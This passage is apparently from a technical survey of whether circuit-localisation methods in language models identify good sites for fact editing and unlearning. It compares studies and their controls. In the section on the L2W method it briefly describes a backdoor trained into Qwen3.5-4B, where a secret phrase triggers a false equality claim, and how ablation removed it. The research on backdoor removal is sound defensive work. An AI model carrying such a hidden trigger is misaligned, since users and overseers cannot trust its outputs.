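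No change to $w$ can fix both verb prompts and keep the pronoun prompt correct. The pronoun input equals 0.35 times the first verb input plus 0.75 times the second, so the outputs are always related the same way. If both verb outputs are negative, the pronoun output is negative too. The engineer would have to edit a different component, even though the original finding about this one was true.

### How little tracing predicted the best layer

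Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, started the dispute. They studied causal tracing, a form of activation patching that earlier researchers had used to decide where to edit facts. It adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer name the city. It then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability comes back:

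$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

For the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, those layers would have a tracing effect of 0.5.

The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. For each fact, the researchers measured the tracing effect of GPT-J's MLP layers, in windows of five, and edited the model to try to replace the right answer with a false one. Their main editing method was ROME, which makes a small change to one weight matrix in one MLP layer. They edited at nine layers and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

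If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero in most layers, and it was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default. The researchers also used regression to measure how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained.

| Predictor | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
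| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These percentages need some care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from the last layer doing badly, and tracing had little left to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods: MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-style edit over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. They also tried other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

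The gains were largest when the editing problem imitated tracing, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer for each fact based on its tracing results.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model builds up at other layers. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, though only some do, so tracing can correctly locate the fact without showing where to edit it. Their results cover only short factual prompts and whole MLP layers, so a finer or different kind of localisation might still help. Their experiments also mostly measure whether the new answer appears, which is a weaker requirement than removing the old one.

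### Editing where the model looks facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used a stricter standard and distinguished two ways to choose an edit site. *Output tracing*, which includes causal tracing, attribution patching and EAP, selects the components whose activations most affect the final answer. The alternative is to work out the stages of a computation and edit the stage where the model looks up the fact.

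The experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In one task, the model had to learn a wrong sport for each of 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup stage, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations after each layer. They chose the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply, because these layers add the sport to the model's representation of the athlete. Later components only extract the sport and put it into the form that the prompt requires.

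The researchers then fine-tuned only the chosen components. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections all had the same number of trainable parameters. In other controls, they trained random MLP components, every MLP component or the whole model.

| Test after editing the athletes | Lookup sites | Output-tracing sites |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the new sport in a multiple-choice question | More than 40% better than any other selection | Barely carries over |
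| Recovers the old sport after retraining on other edited athletes | About 20% | Up to 63% |
| Old sport readable from early layers | Least of all selections | Almost always |

In the retraining test, the model was taught the correct sports for half of the edited athletes and then asked about the other half. With three possible sports, guessing would be right about a third of the time. If the 20% and 63% figures are plain accuracies, 20% is no evidence that the knowledge survived, while 63% is well above chance.

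Guo and colleagues conclude that output tracing tends to select the extraction stage. An edit there changes the answer to the original prompt but leaves the fact in the model, where another route can reach it. On this account, the edits fail on multiple-choice prompts because they don't cover the other routes to the fact.

The advantage appeared only in some tests. When the task was to replace a whole sport with golf, most selections did about equally well, though lookup sites did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. On a broader set of facts, lookup sites again did best on rephrased and multiple-choice questions, but retraining recovered almost nothing for any selection. The evidence for resistance to relearning therefore comes from the athlete task.

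The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Consistent with the 2023 result, Guo and colleagues found that edits at output-tracing sites were often no better than training the whole model. Their positive finding depends on analysing the stages of a particular computation, and a list of the highest-scoring EAP edges doesn't provide that analysis.

### When researchers know where the information is

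In ordinary models, nobody knows where a fact is stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting personal details of invented people in weights chosen in advance. They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on them, updating a separate 5% of the eligible weights for each group. They then tested methods for making a model forget some of the profiles.

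The precision score compares two random weights, one that held the target data and one that didn't. It is how often the unlearning method changed the first weight more, or in a direction more indicative of holding that data. Random changes would score 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method given the locations to edit scored 0.915.

SimNPO, the best existing method, suppressed the email addresses almost as well as the informed method. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about other personal data and asked for the suppressed addresses 200 times per person. The informed method leaked the fewest addresses, but it was no more resistant to leaking phone numbers and driving licence numbers than SimNPO.

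This is good evidence that editing the right weights can help, but planted data may be easier to isolate than facts that a model learned normally. The setup also guaranteed some specificity, because the profiles to forget were in different weights from those to keep. Like the second edit in the example above, AlphaEdit restricts edits to directions that should leave other facts unchanged. It had trouble separating similar data, and with stronger settings it damaged the profiles to keep almost as much as those to forget.

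Knowing the location may not be enough to choose an edit. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which researchers identified the planted site accurately, but that accuracy did not predict which intervention would work better. The best weights to edit depended on the training objective and the type of data.

### Whether a successful edit shows that a behaviour is local

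Researchers also reason in the other direction. When editing a component changes the behaviour as expected, they take this as evidence that the component was responsible. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads.

One editing method selects the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each head's output, pointing from the average false answer towards the average true one. This made answers more truthful, and it worked much better at the selected heads than at random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Random heads are the right control, so this looks like strong evidence for localisation.

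But the method had used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors, so it may have produced poor vectors for the random heads. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the selected set, and about as well as training the output weights of all the heads. When they then edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of the heads each matched the full edit, and none of those five had stood out in the original selection.

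A trained edit can add a signal that the head never carried, and later layers will respond to it. The result shows that a successful edit doesn't establish where the behaviour was located, though it concerns one behaviour in one model, and the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores. A comparison with random sites is fair only if the researcher optimises the edit separately for each site.

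### Circuits that move during training

Most edits train the chosen weights over many steps, but a circuit describes the model before the first step. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning. The effects of individual edges changed a lot, even on examples that the model already answered perfectly. Edges of attention components changed more than those of MLP components.

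Some of this change may be noise. For arithmetic, two circuits extracted from different samples of the same data had a rank correlation of only 0.45 for attention edges, so extracting a circuit again would give a different result even if the model had not changed.

The editing comparison doesn't depend on that question. The researchers trained only the 800 weight matrices in the circuit, or 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Both did better than training everything, but on five tasks, including arithmetic and sentiment, the circuit did not do substantially better than the random selection. They then tried to make Mistral-7B forget either biology facts or induction (continuing a repeated sequence) while still answering general science questions.

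| Target | Weights trained | Error on the target | Accuracy on the retained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology facts | All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology facts | Random selection | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Biology facts | Circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Induction | All | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random selection | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% |

For biology facts, the circuit beat the random selection by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on the retained task. For induction, the gains were 0.3 and 0.8 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the stability of MLP circuits, which matter more for facts. The gains are small in both cases, and most of the benefit on induction came from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

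The researchers did get a clear advantage on arithmetic by using a circuit extracted after ordinary fine-tuning. This supports their explanation that the original circuit is out of date, but an engineer using this method would have to fine-tune the model once to find out which parts to fine-tune.

### Editing facts along EAP-IG circuits

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains with MCircKE, a method designed for a common failure of fact editing. After an edit, a model may correctly name a country's new prime minister but still give the old answer when asked which party the prime minister leads.

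For each fact, they write a prompt that requires several steps, such as naming the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship. In the corrupted prompt, Lionel Messi replaces Santos. They score every edge using EAP-IG with five steps and keep those with the highest absolute scores. The cutoff is 4,000 edges in GPT-2 Large, 10,000 in GPT-2 XL and 5,000 in GPT-J. They then train small additions to the weight matrices in the circuit and freeze everything else.

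In GPT-2 Large, the edited model answered 50.4% of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 35.0% for the best earlier method. The gap was smaller in GPT-J, at 59.3% to 56.3%. The researchers also compared editing the circuit with editing other sites on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large.

| Parts of the model trained | Direct questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
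| Everything | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| MLP blocks only | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random edges | 26.4% | 15.1% |

Many localisation studies lack this control, and the difference is too large to dismiss. But two other explanations remain partly open. Zhao and colleagues gave the random set the same number of edges as the circuit, but edges have no weights of their own. The method trains the matrices that the edges touch, and two sets of 4,000 edges may touch very different numbers of matrices. The circuit search also uses a prompt that chains the relevant facts together, which gives it information about the reasoning chain that methods working from the edited fact alone don't have. A fairer test would extract the circuit from some chains and test the edit on others.

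At a cutoff of 100 to 300 edges, accuracy on direct questions was still about 62%, but accuracy on four-step questions fell to about 25%. Performance levelled off beyond 2,000 edges. An engineer who tested only direct questions could have chosen a circuit far too small for multi-step questions.

Editing changed scores on two general benchmarks by only 0.10% and 0.24%. Such benchmarks are a weak test of specificity, because damage to a few related facts would hardly affect the scores. Circuits for different facts overlapped much more than random sets of components of the same size. Zhao and colleagues see this overlap as a chance to reuse circuits and save computation, but it also means that edits to different facts will often change the same components. They tested only one edit at a time and leave open whether edits interfere with each other.

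### Closing routes until the behaviour disappears

*From Latents to Wires* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem of backup routes. Its method, L2W, removes a behaviour by permanently closing components, which means setting their outputs to zero. It scores components with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how strongly a component's output pushes the model towards a particular word. L2W has no fixed cutoff for these scores. It closes some high-scoring components, tests the model, and looks for more to close wherever the behaviour persists. Once no test prompt produces the behaviour, a second stage reopens components that didn't need to stay closed.

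Backup routes appeared as soon as the researchers removed Qwen3.5-4B's claim to be "Qwen". The model began to say that it came from Alibaba, and the search had to continue. In another test, they trained the same model to say that two different strings were equal whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. They trained only certain neurons to do this, so they could check the search's findings against those neurons.

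The table shows some of the results. The last three columns are scores on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions.

| Behaviour removed | Components closed | Closed after reopening | Before | After removal | After reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret phrase, 8 neurons in one layer | 9 | 1 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Secret phrase, 24 neurons in three layers | 315 | 148 | 79.5 | 54.3 | 64.5 |
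| Qwen's claim about its identity | 115 | 38 | 82.1 | 74.7 | 79.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash's false claim to be Claude | 23 | 4 | 78.0 | 76.9 | 78.4 |

In the one-layer case, the only component still closed at the end was one of the eight trained neurons, which is unusually clear confirmation of localisation. With three layers, the search removed the behaviour after closing 315 components, but only 7 were among the 24 trained neurons. It worked mostly by closing other parts of the model, and instruction-following suffered. Removing a type of refusal also reduced general ability, again by more than most of the other removals did.

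Tests on new prompts found no trace of any removed behaviour, but each identity claim was tested on only three. A behaviour that still appeared half the time would have a 12.5% chance of passing all three. Jin and colleagues compare L2W with another removal method for refusals, but not with closing the same number of randomly chosen components. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the result came from the scoring and how much from repeated testing, since a search that keeps closing components until the tests pass might eventually succeed even with poor scores.

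*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a capability can be removed selectively, by ablating the few attention heads that matter for it. The study identifies those heads from the effects of switching off random groups of heads. Circuit evidence supports ablation more directly than other kinds of edit, because the experiment and the edit are the same operation. Rewriting a fact requires new weights that no ablation has tested.

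### What each kind of evidence supports

The table gives the strongest editing claim that each kind of evidence supports on its own. Necessity and specificity results carry over to an edit only if the edit uses the same replacement value as the experiment. An engineer who plans to delete a component by setting it to zero can't rely on tests that replaced its activations with corrupted values.

| Evidence | Strongest editing claim it supports | What could still go wrong |
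|---|---|---|
| *Sufficiency:* the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour | These components are reasonable candidates for an edit | Backup components may keep the behaviour going, and other tasks may need the circuit |
| *Necessity:* ablating the circuit stops the behaviour | Ablating these components will remove the behaviour on prompts like those tested | The ablation may damage other behaviours, and other phrasings may use another route |
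| *Specificity:* ablating the circuit harms this task much more than others | Ablating these components will remove the behaviour and largely spare the tasks tested | Untested tasks may suffer, and a rewrite may have different effects from an ablation |
| *Stability across methods:* several scoring methods select the same components | The choice of candidates doesn't depend on one scoring method | The methods may share an error, and agreement says nothing about the effects of an edit |
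| *Held-out edit tests:* the edited model passes on new phrasings and related tasks | This edit changes the behaviour and spares the tasks tested | The behaviour may return after retraining, and the site may be no better than a random one |
| *Held-out edit tests with controls:* the edit also beats separately optimised edits at random sites with equally many trainable weights | This site is better than a typical alternative for this kind of edit | Another site may be better still, and later edits may interfere |
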